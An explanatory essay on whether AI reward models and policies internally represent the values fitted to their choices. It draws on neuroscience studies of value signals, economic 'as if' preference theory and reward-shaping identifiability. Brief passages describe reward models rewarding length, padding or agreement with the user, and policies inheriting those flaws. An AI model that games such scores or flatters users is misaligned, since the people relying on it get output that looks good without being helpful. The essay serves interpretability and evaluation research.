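# Checking whether AI reward models and policies represent the values attributed to them, with lessons from neuroscience

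## Inferred rewards, brain signals and reward models

Reward inference means working out an agent's goals from its behavior. Economists do this with shoppers, neuroscientists with monkeys that choose between juices, and AI researchers, more recently, with language models. The result is a reward function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number so that an agent trying to maximize these numbers would behave as the observed agent did.

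A reward function can predict an agent's behaviour well without corresponding to anything inside the agent. A ball rolling into a valley behaves as though it valued low ground, but nothing in the ball represents height. Animals might be different, so neuroscientists look for cells or brain regions whose activity tracks the inferred rewards, though they disagree about whether such a match amounts to representing value. The question now arises for AI in two forms. Companies train language models using a reward model, a second network whose scores are supposed to measure something like helpfulness, and someone needs to check what the scores respond to. Language models also choose between outcomes consistently enough that researchers attribute preferences to them, but these preferences may not correspond to anything inside the network.

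### Reward, value, prediction error and policy

Take a gambler with two slot machines, the running example in Wilson and Collins (2019), *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*. Machine 1 pays a coin on 20% of pulls and machine 2 on 80%, and the gambler starts out ignorant of both figures. The coin is the reward. The gambler's policy is whatever rule, possibly a partly random one, leads from past results to the next pull. The value of a machine is the payout the gambler expects from it, and the prediction error is the payout received minus that expectation. A simple model of learning moves the value by a fixed fraction α of each error:

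new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

With α at 0.1 and a starting value of zero, a payout from machine 2 produces an error of 1 and raises the machine's value to 0.1. A second payout produces an error of 0.9 and raises the value to 0.19. If the third pull pays nothing, the error is −0.19 and the value falls to 0.171. After enough pulls, the value fluctuates around 0.8.

Each pull in this game has no effect on later ones, so value is just the reward expected from the next pull. When actions affect later rewards, value is the total future reward expected from a state, and a prediction error can occur before any reward arrives. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, apply this to a language model solving a mathematics problem. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so the value of a partial solution is the probability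 that the model will go on to reach the correct answer. If a new paragraph raises that probability from 0.4 to 0.9, the prediction error is +0.5 (ignoring any discount for delay). They call the units in the network that track the prediction error "dopamine neurons", after the brain cells whose firing tracks prediction errors in animals.

Studies of economic choice use "value" in a different sense, to mean how much an option is worth to the chooser, for example when choosing between three drops of water and one drop of sugar water. Value in this sense doesn't require a sequence of future rewards.

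### Fitting values to choices

An observer of the gambler sees pulls and payouts, never values. Getting from one to the other takes an assumption about how values produce choices, and the usual one is the softmax rule:

P(option k) = exp(βQₖ) / Σᵢ exp(βQᵢ)

Q is an option's value and β sets how reliably the chooser takes the better option. At β = 0 every choice is a coin toss; at a very large β the best option nearly always wins. For two options the rule shrinks to

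P(2 over 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q₂ − Q₁)))

If machine 1 has a value of 0.2, machine 2 has a value of 0.8 and β is 5, then the difference of 0.6 times 5 is 3, and the formula gives a 95% chance of choosing machine 2. If β is 1, the chance falls to 65%.

Fitting reverses this calculation by inferring values from choices. If someone takes option 2 on 95 occasions out of 100, the odds are 19 to 1, and the logarithm of 19 is about 2.9, so β(Q₂ − Q₁) must be about 2.9. The choices determine only this product, so a careless chooser with a strong preference and a careful one with a weak preference can produce identical records. Adding ten to both values also leaves the predicted choices unchanged. When there are many options, or values shift as the chooser learns, software searches for the numbers that make the whole record of choices most probable, which is called maximum likelihood.

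The Bradley–Terry model, which AI researchers use more often, is the same formula with β included in the scores: the probability that i beats j is exp(uᵢ) / (exp(uᵢ) + exp(uⱼ)). A related model lets each option's value vary between occasions according to a normal distribution. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted this second model to language models' choices among 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot.

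### From choices to neurons

Most neuroscience laboratories follow the same basic procedure. Researchers fit values to a subject's choices, compute the quantities the fitted model implies for each trial, and test whether a neural measurement rises and falls with those quantities.

Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, offered mice sugar water on one side and plain water on the other, in amounts that varied from trial to trial. Odours signalled what was on offer, and the mouse chose by licking a spout. They fitted the choices with a two-option softmax on the logarithm of the ratio of quantities. In one session, the relative value of the drinks was 2.2, meaning that 2.2 units of water were worth one of sugar water to that mouse. The steepness of the curve, which corresponds to β, was 2.1. With these values, the formula predicts that the mouse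 chooses four units of water over one of sugar water about 78% of the time, and one over one about 16% of the time.

The relative value then puts every offer on a common scale, so the experimenter can compute the value of the left offer, or of the chosen drink, on any trial. Kuwabara and colleagues recorded 717 cells in the lateral orbital area, a region behind the forehead. They kept 565 responses that varied with the task, where a response is one cell's firing rate in one time window. They regressed each response separately on 12 candidate variables, some of which were not values. Four variables accounted for 91% of the responses that any of the 12 could explain. Two of the four were values, the value offered on the same side as the recorded hemisphere and the value of the chosen drink. The other two were the chosen side and the position of the sugar water. An experimenter who had tested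 only values could not have seen that cells unrelated to value were mixed in with the rest.

For one measurement and one variable, the regression is short. Katahira and Toyama (2021), in *Revisiting the importance of model fitting for model-based fMRI*, write it as

yₜ = b × Vₜ + noise

where yₜ is the neural signal on trial t, Vₜ is the value the model computes for that trial, and b is the slope. A slope reliably different from zero counts as a hit. To see how much the fit matters, they simulated a neural signal that followed value exactly, apart from noise, in a learner with a learning rate of 0.5. Values computed with the right learning rate correlated with the signal at 0.94. Values computed with a badly wrong rate of 0.2 still managed 0.78. So a strong correlation is poor evidence that the fitted model is right in its details, quite apart from the hits that arise by chance or through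 some correlated variable.

The procedure is most informative when two theories of the values predict different signals. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011), 17 people made a first choice between two symbols. Each symbol led to its own pair of further options 70% of the time, and otherwise to the other symbol's pair. The further options paid money with slowly drifting probabilities. Suppose a first choice leads to the other symbol's pair and the person then wins. Someone who repeats what paid off will pick the same symbol again, while someone who uses a map of the task will switch, because the other symbol is more likely to lead back to the winning option. The choices showed a mixture of the two strategies, with a median weight of 61% on repetition and 39% on the map.

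Daw and colleagues then computed each person's prediction errors under both theories and regressed brain scans on them. Signals in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives dopamine, reflected both kinds of error, whereas the standard account held that the region carried only the repetition learner's. People whose choices relied more on the map also had striatal signals that reflected its errors more strongly. This agreement between two separate measurements supports the fitted values better than either regression alone.

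### Worms on a temperature gradient

Experiments with slot machines or juice spouts offer a defined set of options. An animal moving freely has no such set, so researchers use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour over time. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, applied it to *C. elegans*, a roundworm with a simple nervous system. Worms raised at 20°C with food later seek out that temperature, while worms raised at 20°C without food avoid it.

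The researchers put 80 to 150 worms at a time on a plate that was warmer at one end, tracked them for an hour, and noted the temperature each worm felt and how fast it was changing. Their model assumes that a worm weighs reward against the effort of departing from the path on which inertia would carry it. Under that assumption,

P(next state) ∝ P(next state by inertia alone) × exp(v(next state))

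where v is value in the sense of future reward, net of effort. This is softmax again, with inertia giving some states a head start. Maximum likelihood gives v (with a penalty on jagged solutions, since the data were patchy), and a further equation converts v into the reward function.

For fed worms, the fitted function was highest at a steady 20°C. It favoured warming below 20°C and cooling above it, so fed worms were using both the temperature and its rate of change. For starved worms, the function dipped at 20°C, and their movement no longer depended on the rate of change. When the researchers killed the heat-sensing AFD neurons in fed worms, those worms also stopped depending on the rate of change.

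AFD neurons register changes in temperature, which are an input to the fitted function. Killing them shows that the worm needs this input, but doesn't locate the value function in the worm. Yamaguchi and colleagues never compared the inferred values with recorded neural activity. They proposed doing so in larger animals, arguing that the rewards a freely moving animal represents internally are hard to identify by other means. Any such comparison would depend on the choices made in the inference. The function covers temperature and its rate of change because the researchers supplied those two variables. They checked that the pair predicted fed worms' movements better than temperature alone, but no fit can reveal a preference about a variable that wasn't included.

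### Reward models, and the tools for looking inside

A reward model is also a set of values fitted to choices, in this case people's choices between texts. Developers usually start from a language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with a readout that gives one number. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining such networks, writes the readout as

r = w · h + b

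where h is the network's internal state at the end of the text, w is a fixed list of weights and b is a constant. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a person (or another AI) preferred. Training adjusts the network to make those labels probable under the Bradley–Terry formula. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other 1, the formula gives the label a probability of 73% and the penalty, its negative logarithm, is 0.31. With the scores the wrong way round the penalty is 1.31, and training pushes them apart.

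A trained reward model is useful because it can score texts that nobody has compared. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the policy (the language model that people will use) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the policy more likely to write the kinds of answers that score highly.

Checking any of this from inside the network takes several techniques. Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way from input to output. An 8-billion-parameter model of the kind Nadaf studied has 4,096 of them per layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers can copy out all of them, which nobody can do when recording from a brain.

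A probe is a small model trained to predict some quantity from activations. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, trained a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, to predict which of two replies a person had preferred. The probe was correct on about 61% of pairs outside its training data, compared with 50% for guessing.

Unlike probes, which only observe, the remaining techniques change what happens inside the network. Steering adds a direction to the activations during a run, at a chosen strength, to see how the output changes. Ablation removes part of the network or sets it to zero. Xu and colleagues zeroed the 1% of units in one early layer that best predicted value, and accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75% to 37%, while zeroing a random 1% did no harm. They call this result preliminary because the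 chosen units may overlap with units whose activations are simply large, and zeroing those could lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to value. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. In a reward model, Nadaf's library can take one component's activations from the rejected answer, insert them while the network reads the preferred answer, and measure how much the score changes.

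### Three things one might want to check

"Does the AI value what we think it values?" runs together three questions about different objects.

A reward model is built to output a reward signal, so we know that the signal exists. We still need to check whether the signal tracks helpfulness or something that tends to accompany helpfulness in the training pairs, such as length, confident phrasing or agreement with the user.

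Another question is what the policy has learned from training on those scores. Nadaf writes that a policy inherits a reward model's wrong preferences "exactly, often amplified". The amplification is plausible, but "exactly" is too strong. Training affects the policy only through the scores of answers it wrote, and several dispositions could earn the same scores on those answers but different scores on new ones. So examining the reward model is no substitute for examining the policy. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) describes a direct approach, which is to run the trained policy on a preferred and a rejected answer, subtract one set of activations from the other, and train a probe at each layer to tell which was subtracted from which. If the probes succeed, the policy carries information about which answers people like, though it could carry that information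 without aiming to produce such answers.

The remaining question is whether values fitted to the policy's own choices exist inside it. This question most resembles the work on mice and gamblers, and answering it requires no reward model. Mazeika and colleagues warn that a reward model that guides a language model's training is not a record of that language model's values. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for such values in Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. They had it choose repeatedly which of two tasks to carry out, fitted a value to each task in a pool of 6,000, and trained a linear probe to predict those values from the model's activations. On tasks the probe had never seen, its predictions correlated with the fitted values at 0.87. A probe trained on a separate network that only encodes the content of text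 did worse, which suggests that Gemma's activations contain information about its preferences beyond the subject of the task.

However, the fitted values depended on the prompt, much as the worms' values depended on whether they had been fed. When a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, its choices changed so much that the new values correlated slightly negatively with the old ones. Fitted values for a language model therefore describe the model under a particular prompt.

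## What counts as representing a value

Gilg and colleagues could predict Gemma's fitted values from its activations. Whether Gemma represents those values depends on what "represents" means, and people use the word for at least three claims. The first is that the system behaves as if it had the values. The second is that an outsider can decode the values from the system's internals. The third, which people usually care about most, is that the system itself uses the decoded quantity to choose.

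Storing a value, using it to choose, and making choices that fit a set of values are different things, and one can easily occur without another. A waiter who remembers that a regular customer prefers sugar water to plain water has that preference stored somewhere, and a good enough brain scan might find it, but it doesn't affect what the waiter drinks. A mouse might compute values on every trial and also have a strong habit of licking left. Values would then partly drive its choices, even though no tidy set of values fitted them.

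| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The system behaves as if it had the value | Values fitted to some choices predict others, including choices in new situations | Choices that no set of values fits, such as a stable cycle of A over B, B over C and C over A; or a fit that fails on new choices |
| The value can be decoded from its internals | A readout of internal signals predicts the value of options outside its training data, and does better than a readout of things that merely accompany value | The readout does no better than chance on new options, or no better than the accompanying quantities do |
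| The system uses the decoded quantity to choose | Raising or lowering the signal shifts choices in the predicted direction | Changing the signal leaves choices as they were |

Negative results are not conclusive evidence that a value isn't represented. If a linear probe fails, the value may be represented in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. If an attempt to change the signal has no effect, the experimenter has to show that the manipulation worked. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (Gardner, Conroy et al., 2018) reports such a check, in which the inactivation disrupted a different task in the same rats.

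### The "as if" position

Many economists are content with the claim about behaviour. Its best-known defence is Milton Friedman's from 1953, which critics at Mises Wire and Evonomics quote and attack. For example, we can predict an expert billiards player's shots well by supposing that the player knows the complicated formulas for the best directions of travel. Nobody thinks the player does these calculations. Friedman argued that the hypothesis works because a player who couldn't reach much the same result wouldn't be an expert.

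Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer took this further in a 2008 essay defending what they called mindless economics. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find three claims in it: economic theories should be tested only against choices, two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory, and a theory should describe people as maximizing something. On this view a brain scan can't contradict an economic model, because the model doesn't describe the brain. Noahpinion (2015) quotes Gul and Pesendorfer's view that only choices, never a physiological examination, could reveal risk aversion. They also argued that a theory built on other evidence either predicts different choices, in which case choices can test it, or makes no difference to economics.

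The dilemma is a serious one, and some of the standard objections don't address it. Dietrich and List point out that a theory's content can go beyond its evidence, as when archaeologists dig up pots but theorize about societies. That is true, but an economist who only wants to forecast purchases can ignore it. The "as if" position is weaker on the forecasts themselves. Fitted values summarize choices in the situations where somebody observed them, and if they are only a summary, there is little reason to expect them to predict choices in other situations.

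Dietrich and List discuss an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one, but when the large apple is gone, the guest takes the small one. No single set of values for the apples can produce both choices, because the medium apple would have to be worth more than the small one the first time and less the second. An economist could explain both choices by giving each apple a separate value in each context, or by supposing that the guest likes big apples but thinks it rude to take the biggest. If the guest were alone in a kitchen with all three apples, the politeness account would predict that the guest takes the large one. The context-by-context values would give no prediction, because nobody has fitted values for that context.

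Gul and Pesendorfer could reply that we need only watch what the guest does in the kitchen. That's right, but someone who has to predict what the guest will do needs other evidence about which account is true. Dietrich and List suggest verbal reports, psychological data and, occasionally, evidence from the brain.

The oldest example of fitted values, the St. Petersburg game, shows the same weakness. The player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and heads on toss n pays 2ⁿ⁻¹ dollars. Each possible ending adds 50 cents to the expected payout:

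expected payout = Σ 2ⁿ⁻¹ × (1/2)ⁿ = ½ + ½ + ½ + … = ∞

Yet people won't pay even $10 to play. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people value money by its logarithm. On that scale, ignoring the player's existing wealth, the game is worth exactly $2, because the expected logarithm of the payout is log 2. The neuroscientists Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), report that a curve fitted to people's actual behaviour in this game has to flatten so quickly that it doesn't fit their other choices. Kay makes the related complaint that to predict the result of a billiards game, one has to know where the player falls short of the formulas.

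Dietrich and List believe that preferences are real mental states, but they don't think economists should replace them with brain processes. Suppose a cat walks into the kitchen while its owner is preparing food. An explanation in terms of its nerve cells would be extremely complicated, and nobody could adjust it if the food moved to the living room. The explanation that the cat wants food and believes it is in the kitchen is easy to adjust. Internal evidence is useful when it helps decide between explanations of this second kind that fit the same past behaviour but give different predictions.

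### Hayden and Niv's case against value

Neuroeconomists, who look for economic quantities in the brain, mostly assume that the "as if" story is literally true, and that the brain assigns each option a value, compares the values and picks the option with the highest. Hayden and Niv think this assumption has escaped scrutiny. By value they mean a single number for the worth of one item. The number is cardinal, so an orange has an amount of value that doesn't depend on the alternatives, and it is a common currency, so oranges, effort and free time can all be measured on the same scale. (In reinforcement learning terms, this is closer to reward than to total future reward.) They accept that brains can compute such numbers when they need to, but claim that brains don't choose this way by default, so one convincing demonstration in one task wouldn't refute them.

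Hayden and Niv begin with the difficulty of measuring value. Different ways of asking people what they prefer give different answers. Some people consistently prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is impossible if each option has a fixed value. Experimenters can also make someone choose an item more often just by drawing attention to it, without changing what the item delivers. A modeller could fit these results by letting the value of an apple depend on whether the chooser has just looked at an orange, and by adding a value for pressing the same button twice, but value would then restate the history of choices without explaining it. Hayden and Niv favour the view of the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic that people construct preferences when asked for them.

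Given this evidence, we can't assume that consistent values underlie choices. The evidence doesn't rule them out, though, because choices could be a poor measure of a real value, just as a bad thermometer can give wrong readings of a real temperature.

Choosing doesn't require assigning a value to each option. Someone looking for a flat can compare all the flats on rent, stop if there is a clear winner, and otherwise move on to size. This procedure, the priority heuristic, reproduces several well-known oddities in how people choose between gambles, including some circular preferences. In experiments where people uncover information piece by piece, they tend to compare all the options on one attribute before moving to the next, which would be an odd order for calculating a total for each option.

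Such systems can still contain signals that look like value. A honeybee swarm picks a nest site from candidates that differ in about 20 ways. Each scout makes rough checks of three or four of these features and advertises the site to other bees if it seems good enough. Scouts for different sites then compete for recruits until one site wins. A scout's signal correlates weakly with the site's overall quality, so a researcher recording from scouts would find a "value signal", although no scout has worked out the site's value.

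Hayden and Niv suspect that many recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex (the region behind the eyes where most of this search has taken place) are similar. In the 1999 study that first reported value cells there, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. These responses look like the result of comparing the rewards, whereas a common currency would have to be an input to that comparison. The cells may also encode which option is present. With only three or four options, some cells will by chance fire most for the best option and least for the worst.

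Hayden and Niv propose two tests. If value is cardinal, the response to two pictures that each promise 0.1 ml of juice, in a combination the animal has never seen, should resemble the response to one picture that promises 0.2 ml. The response should also not change when an experimenter shifts preferences by mere exposure, which in principle leaves the item's value unchanged. Passing the addition test is good evidence against the identity explanation, but a cell that tracked the volume of juice would pass it too. One objection to the exposure test is that familiar things really are worth more to the chooser. Hayden and Niv partly concede this. If value never differs from preference, no experiment can separate value neurons from preference neurons, and if it does differ, it isn't clear how to define value.

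### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

Their alternative comes from reinforcement learning, where many algorithms adjust the policy directly. In an actor-critic system, the critic learns to predict the reward that will follow from a situation, averaged over the actions the system tends to take there. The actor holds a weight for each action, which goes up when the action turns out better than the critic predicted and down when it turns out worse.

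Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. Always taking the third is a perfect policy, and so is always taking the fourth. Chance early in learning pushes the actor towards one of them, and its final weights may be 0, 0, 1 and 0. These weights no longer show that the second action is better than the first, or that the fourth is as good as the third. The critic can't supply this information because it never stored a separate value for each action.

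An observer who fitted values to this actor's choices would conclude that it greatly preferred the third option to the fourth, though both give the same reward. The fitted values would predict its choices very well in this task but would fail if the third option were removed, because both they and the actor would rank the remaining options on almost no evidence.

An experiment by Palminteri and colleagues (2015), which Hayden and Niv describe, provides evidence that people learn like this. People learned which of two options paid out more often and, separately, which of two others cost them money less often. When they then had to choose between the worse option from the first pair and the better option from the second, they tended to pick the second, which had been the right answer in its own pair. Hayden and Niv say value learning can't explain this. The result does rule out values on one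 absolute scale, but a learner that scored each option against the average of its pair would make the same mistake, and that learner would still have values of a sort. So the experiment is stronger evidence against a common currency than against value signals in general.

### The reply, and the dispute as of 2025

Researchers who think the orbitofrontal cortex represents value answer the comparison objection by distinguishing between types of cells. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) describes three groups in monkeys choosing between juices. Offer value cells encode the value of one offer, chosen juice cells encode which juice the monkey picks, and chosen value cells encode the value of whatever it picks. If that is right, the region represents both the inputs to the comparison and its results,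 and a study that found only comparison-like signals measured only part of the circuit. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* adds that these neurons keep encoding the same thing whatever the alternatives are, which Hayden and Niv say a common currency requires. Hayden and Niv knew of such results but thought most studies supported the opposite conclusion.

The orbitofrontal cortex may carry both kinds of signal. In *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making*, epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains reported how much they valued various snacks. Activity at some orbitofrontal sites rose with the value of the snack, while activity at others depended on the value of snacks offered earlier. Although individual neurons respond in varied ways, *Reliable population code for subjective economic value from heterogeneous neuronal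 signals* finds a reliable value signal in the population. The study used gambles designed to check that monkeys' choices were orderly enough to define a value.

The range of goods involved is further evidence for a common currency. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, though sceptical of the idea, acknowledges that the same regions respond to the subjective value of money, smells, tastes, faces and landscapes, and that activity in one part follows the rate at which a person trades money for looking at attractive faces. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* treats the agreement among behavioural, response-time, modelling and imaging studies as the main argument. That agreement is persuasive if the studies have different weaknesses, but adding more goods doesn't help much if they share a confound, such as attention, which rises with the value of nearly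 anything. Defenders therefore emphasise experiments in which stimulating the region changes choices, such as those in *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and colleagues, 2020).

Value signals also appear in many brain areas. Stott and Redish (2015), in *Representations of Value in the Brain*, note that they occur even in the primary visual cortex, and that studies of rats had found abstract value in the ventral striatum but mostly not in the orbitofrontal cortex. Several areas might carry the same signal, though subtle differences between their signals make that unlikely. The brain might instead have several decision systems, each with its own valuation, and these valuations might not agree. Or value might be adjusting signals about something else, as when a visual cell responds more strongly to a target that brings a larger reward,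 and such a cell will pass many decoding tests for value.

According to Barack's review *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025), the main rival to the value theory is now the task-state theory, which holds that the orbitofrontal cortex tracks what situation the animal is in and what can follow from it. At a street corner, the states might be standing on the south side, reaching the north side, and being in hospital. Choosing to walk leads to one of the last two, each with some probability. Value can be one component of a state, so the theories overlap.

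Some lesion results are hard to reconcile with the theory that the orbitofrontal cortex stores what options are worth. Monkeys with damage there learn which objects bring food as well as healthy monkeys do. But after eating their fill of a favourite food, they often keep choosing the object paired with it, whereas healthy monkeys switch. Neurons in the region also encode the current rule of a game, which isn't a value. Some defenders reply that value for choosing differs from value for learning, so evidence about learning is irrelevant. The distinction is fair, but it narrows the theory. Others distinguish updating a value from retrieving it.

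The task-state theory easily explains the rule neurons. It also explains why animals with orbitofrontal damage might struggle when the rewarded and unrewarded objects swap roles: they treat the situations before and after the swap as the same and have to relearn slowly. But recent lesion studies that Barack cites found that they don't struggle. Monkeys with extensive orbitofrontal damage have also performed normally on a task that required them to track an unmarked strategy, and other regions, including the hippocampus, seem to represent task states too. One compromise is that the orbitofrontal cortex sets or updates the values of states that other areas represent. Barack calls the debate "lively and ongoing", although nobody doubted during more than two decades of recordings that the activity correlates with value.

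### Reward models and policies

Much of this dispute doesn't apply to reward models, because they are built to output a score and the training code shows how that score changes the policy. Researchers still need to check what the score depends on. If padding an answer with repetition reliably raises its score, the score isn't measuring helpfulness, even if it predicts people's choices well on ordinary answers.

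Even this scalar may not be a common currency. Training only compares answers to the same prompt, so a network that added ten points to the score of every answer to a cooking prompt would have the same training loss. A recipe that scores 4 is therefore not necessarily better than a poem that scores 3.

Policies are where Hayden and Niv's argument matters most. Direct learning of policies is a conjecture about brains, but reinforcement learning from human feedback commonly works this way. Some versions use a critic to supply the expected score, and developers typically don't need it once training is over. The model that people use is the actor. It outputs probabilities for the next token, and the training doesn't require it to contain a number for how good each possible answer would be. Like the actor with its four juices, it could drift towards one of two equally good answers, and an observer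 would then read a preference into its choices. (Developers often penalize the policy for moving far from its starting point, which limits the drift.)

A policy may still have developed such numbers because they were useful for something. Gilg and colleagues' probe supports the decoding claim for Gemma but leaves open whether Gemma uses the information the probe decodes. Xu and colleagues' units concern value in the other sense, the chance of eventually getting a mathematics problem right. A model could represent that chance accurately without assigning more worth to one outcome than another, so finding a representation of the chance is poor evidence that the model also represents worth.

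Finding no value signal in a policy should provide little reassurance, because a policy can consistently favor an option without representing its value. The actor with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0 always chooses the third juice but contains no number for what that juice is worth.

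## Which differences between reward functions can be seen inside

Researchers who find a signal inside an agent that looks like a value or a prediction error still have to work out which reward function it belongs to, and they can't do that from behaviour alone. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, however much data there is, whether it consists of demonstrations of an agent acting or comparisons between sequences of actions. An internal signal is extra evidence, so it might distinguish between these reward functions. Whether it does depends on the kind of signal, and a prediction error is less informative than one would hope.

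### Rewards for getting part of the way

Suppose a rat runs from a start box through a middle room to an end box, where it gets a drop of juice. It may care only about the juice, or it may also like entering the middle room and dislike leaving it just as much. Its behaviour would be the same either way, because the rat leaves the room every time it enters, so the like and dislike cancel out.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied the general case. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward r for moving from s to the next state s′ into

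r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the fraction of its worth that a reward keeps for each step of delay (γ = 1 means that delay costs nothing). They proved that this change never alters which policy is best. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't either. Any change of another kind can make the agent do worse by the original rewards, unless one knows more about the environment. Programmers use the trick to encourage a learning agent along the way without changing what it should end up doing.

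The reason is that the added terms cancel. Along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, they sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every term except −Φ(s₀) appears once with a plus and once with a minus. (The potential has to be zero where the path ends, or discounting has to make the distant future negligible.) All paths from a given state therefore lose the same amount, which gives

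V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

The value Q of taking a particular action in s falls by Φ(s) too. An action's advantage is Q − V, or how much better the action is than what the agent usually does there, and the potential drops out of it. So softmax choices stay the same, since they depend only on differences between the Qs. The potential also drops out of the prediction error δ:

δ′ = r′ + γV′(s′) − V′(s)

= [r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)]

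= r + γV(s′) − V(s) = δ

A researcher who recorded the prediction error perfectly on every trial still couldn't choose between r and r′.

In the rat example, suppose γ is 1, the juice is worth 1, and the potential is 0.4 in the middle room and 0 elsewhere. Once the rat has learned the route, the numbers are as follows.

| | Likes only juice (r) | Also likes the middle room (r′) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for reaching the middle room | 0 | 0.4 |
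| Reward for going on to the juice | 1 | 0.6 |
| Value of the start box | 1 | 1 |
| Value of the middle room | 1 | 0.6 |
| Error on reaching the middle room | 0 | 0 |
| Error when the juice arrives | 0 | 0 |
| Error when the juice is missing | −1 | −1 |

In the last row, where the juice is removed, the error is −1 under r′ as well as under r. Under r′ the rat expects 0.6 from the final step but gets −0.4, because it still dislikes leaving the middle room. Lifting the rat without warning from its cage into the middle room doesn't distinguish r from r′ either. If the cage has a value and a potential of zero, the error is 1 under r, and under r′ it is 0.4 for arriving plus 0.6 for what is still to come, which is also 1.

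Errors early in learning can identify the reward function only if we know what the agent expected at the start. If all values start at zero, the errors on the first run are 0 and then 1 under r, but 0.4 and then 0.6 under r′. However, a rat that likes only juice and starts out expecting 0.4 from the middle room also has errors of 0.4 and then 0.6. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that gets the extra rewards and one that instead starts with the potential built into its values make the same updates throughout learning.

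A signal for state value is more useful. If the rat likes only juice, a cell that tracks state value should fire equally in the start box and the middle room. Under r′, its response, measured from its rate at zero value, should be 40% lower in the middle room. The researcher still has to know how much the rat discounts, because a response 10% lower in the start box than in the middle room fits both a juice-only rat with γ = 0.9 and a rat that doesn't discount and has a potential of about −0.11 in the middle room.

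Probing a neural network can also fail to distinguish r from r′, because someone has to compute the probe's training labels from an assumed reward function. If the activations contain enough information about the current state for weighted sums to recover both V and Φ, another weighted sum can recover V − Φ. A probe trained on the values for r and one trained on the values for r′ will then both be highly accurate. Only a signal that was fixed before anyone chose the labels, such as the output of a critic, can show the difference. A language model in use normally has no critic, and choosing well requires only the advantages, so the model may contain no evidence for r over r′.

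If both rats behave the same way, the difference between r and r′ hardly matters for predicting the rat, but it can matter when someone reuses the inferred rewards. Suppose a less patient agent with γ = 0.5 gets the same rewards and can also take an exit from the start box for an immediate reward of 0.6. Under r, the juice is worth 0.5 to this agent, so it takes the exit. Under r′ (still computed with γ = 1), the route to the juice is worth 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, so it goes for the juice.

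### Scale, and offsets between prompts

If the juice is worth 3 instead of 1, every value, advantage and prediction error triples, but the best policy stays the same. Suppose a neuron's firing drops by 6 spikes per second when the juice is missing. That could mean 6 spikes per unit of reward if the juice is worth 1, or 2 spikes per unit if it is worth 3. Nobody knows how many spikes correspond to a unit of reward, so the recording can't determine the reward's scale. Activations in a network have the same problem, since one can often double a unit's activation and halve its outgoing weights without changing the output.

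A drop twice as large indicates a reward twice as large only if the signal is a straight-line function of the error. Caplin and Dean (2007), in *The Neuroeconomic Theory of Learning*, argue that neuroscientists had been assuming this without justifying it. In their basic theory, if one set of rewards fits a prediction-error signal, so does any other set that ranks everything in the same order. Inferring the sizes of rewards requires stronger assumptions or a separate measurement of the reward scale, such as the utility curves that *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* obtained from risky choices.

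The main ambiguity in reward models is the one the cooking prompts illustrated earlier. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) between the scores of two answers to a prompt x, so adding any function f(x) of the prompt to both scores leaves the predicted preference unchanged. This is the single-step version of the rat example, in which the prompt is the state, the answer ends the episode, and f is −Φ. Adding f(x) is harmless when training a policy because it changes the score of every answer to the prompt by the same amount.

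Unlike the rat's liking for the middle room, this offset is in plain view, because the reward model outputs it. But the preference labels never constrained it, so it isn't evidence of a preference. That can badly mislead anyone who trains a probe on raw scores. If offsets vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 3, and answers to one prompt vary with a standard deviation of 1, then prompts account for 9 parts in 10 of the variance. A probe that recognised only the prompt could reach a correlation of 0.95 with the scores and know nothing about which answers are good. The remedy is to test the probe on differences between answers to the same prompt. (If what one wants is a meaningful offset, people would have to compare answers to different prompts.)

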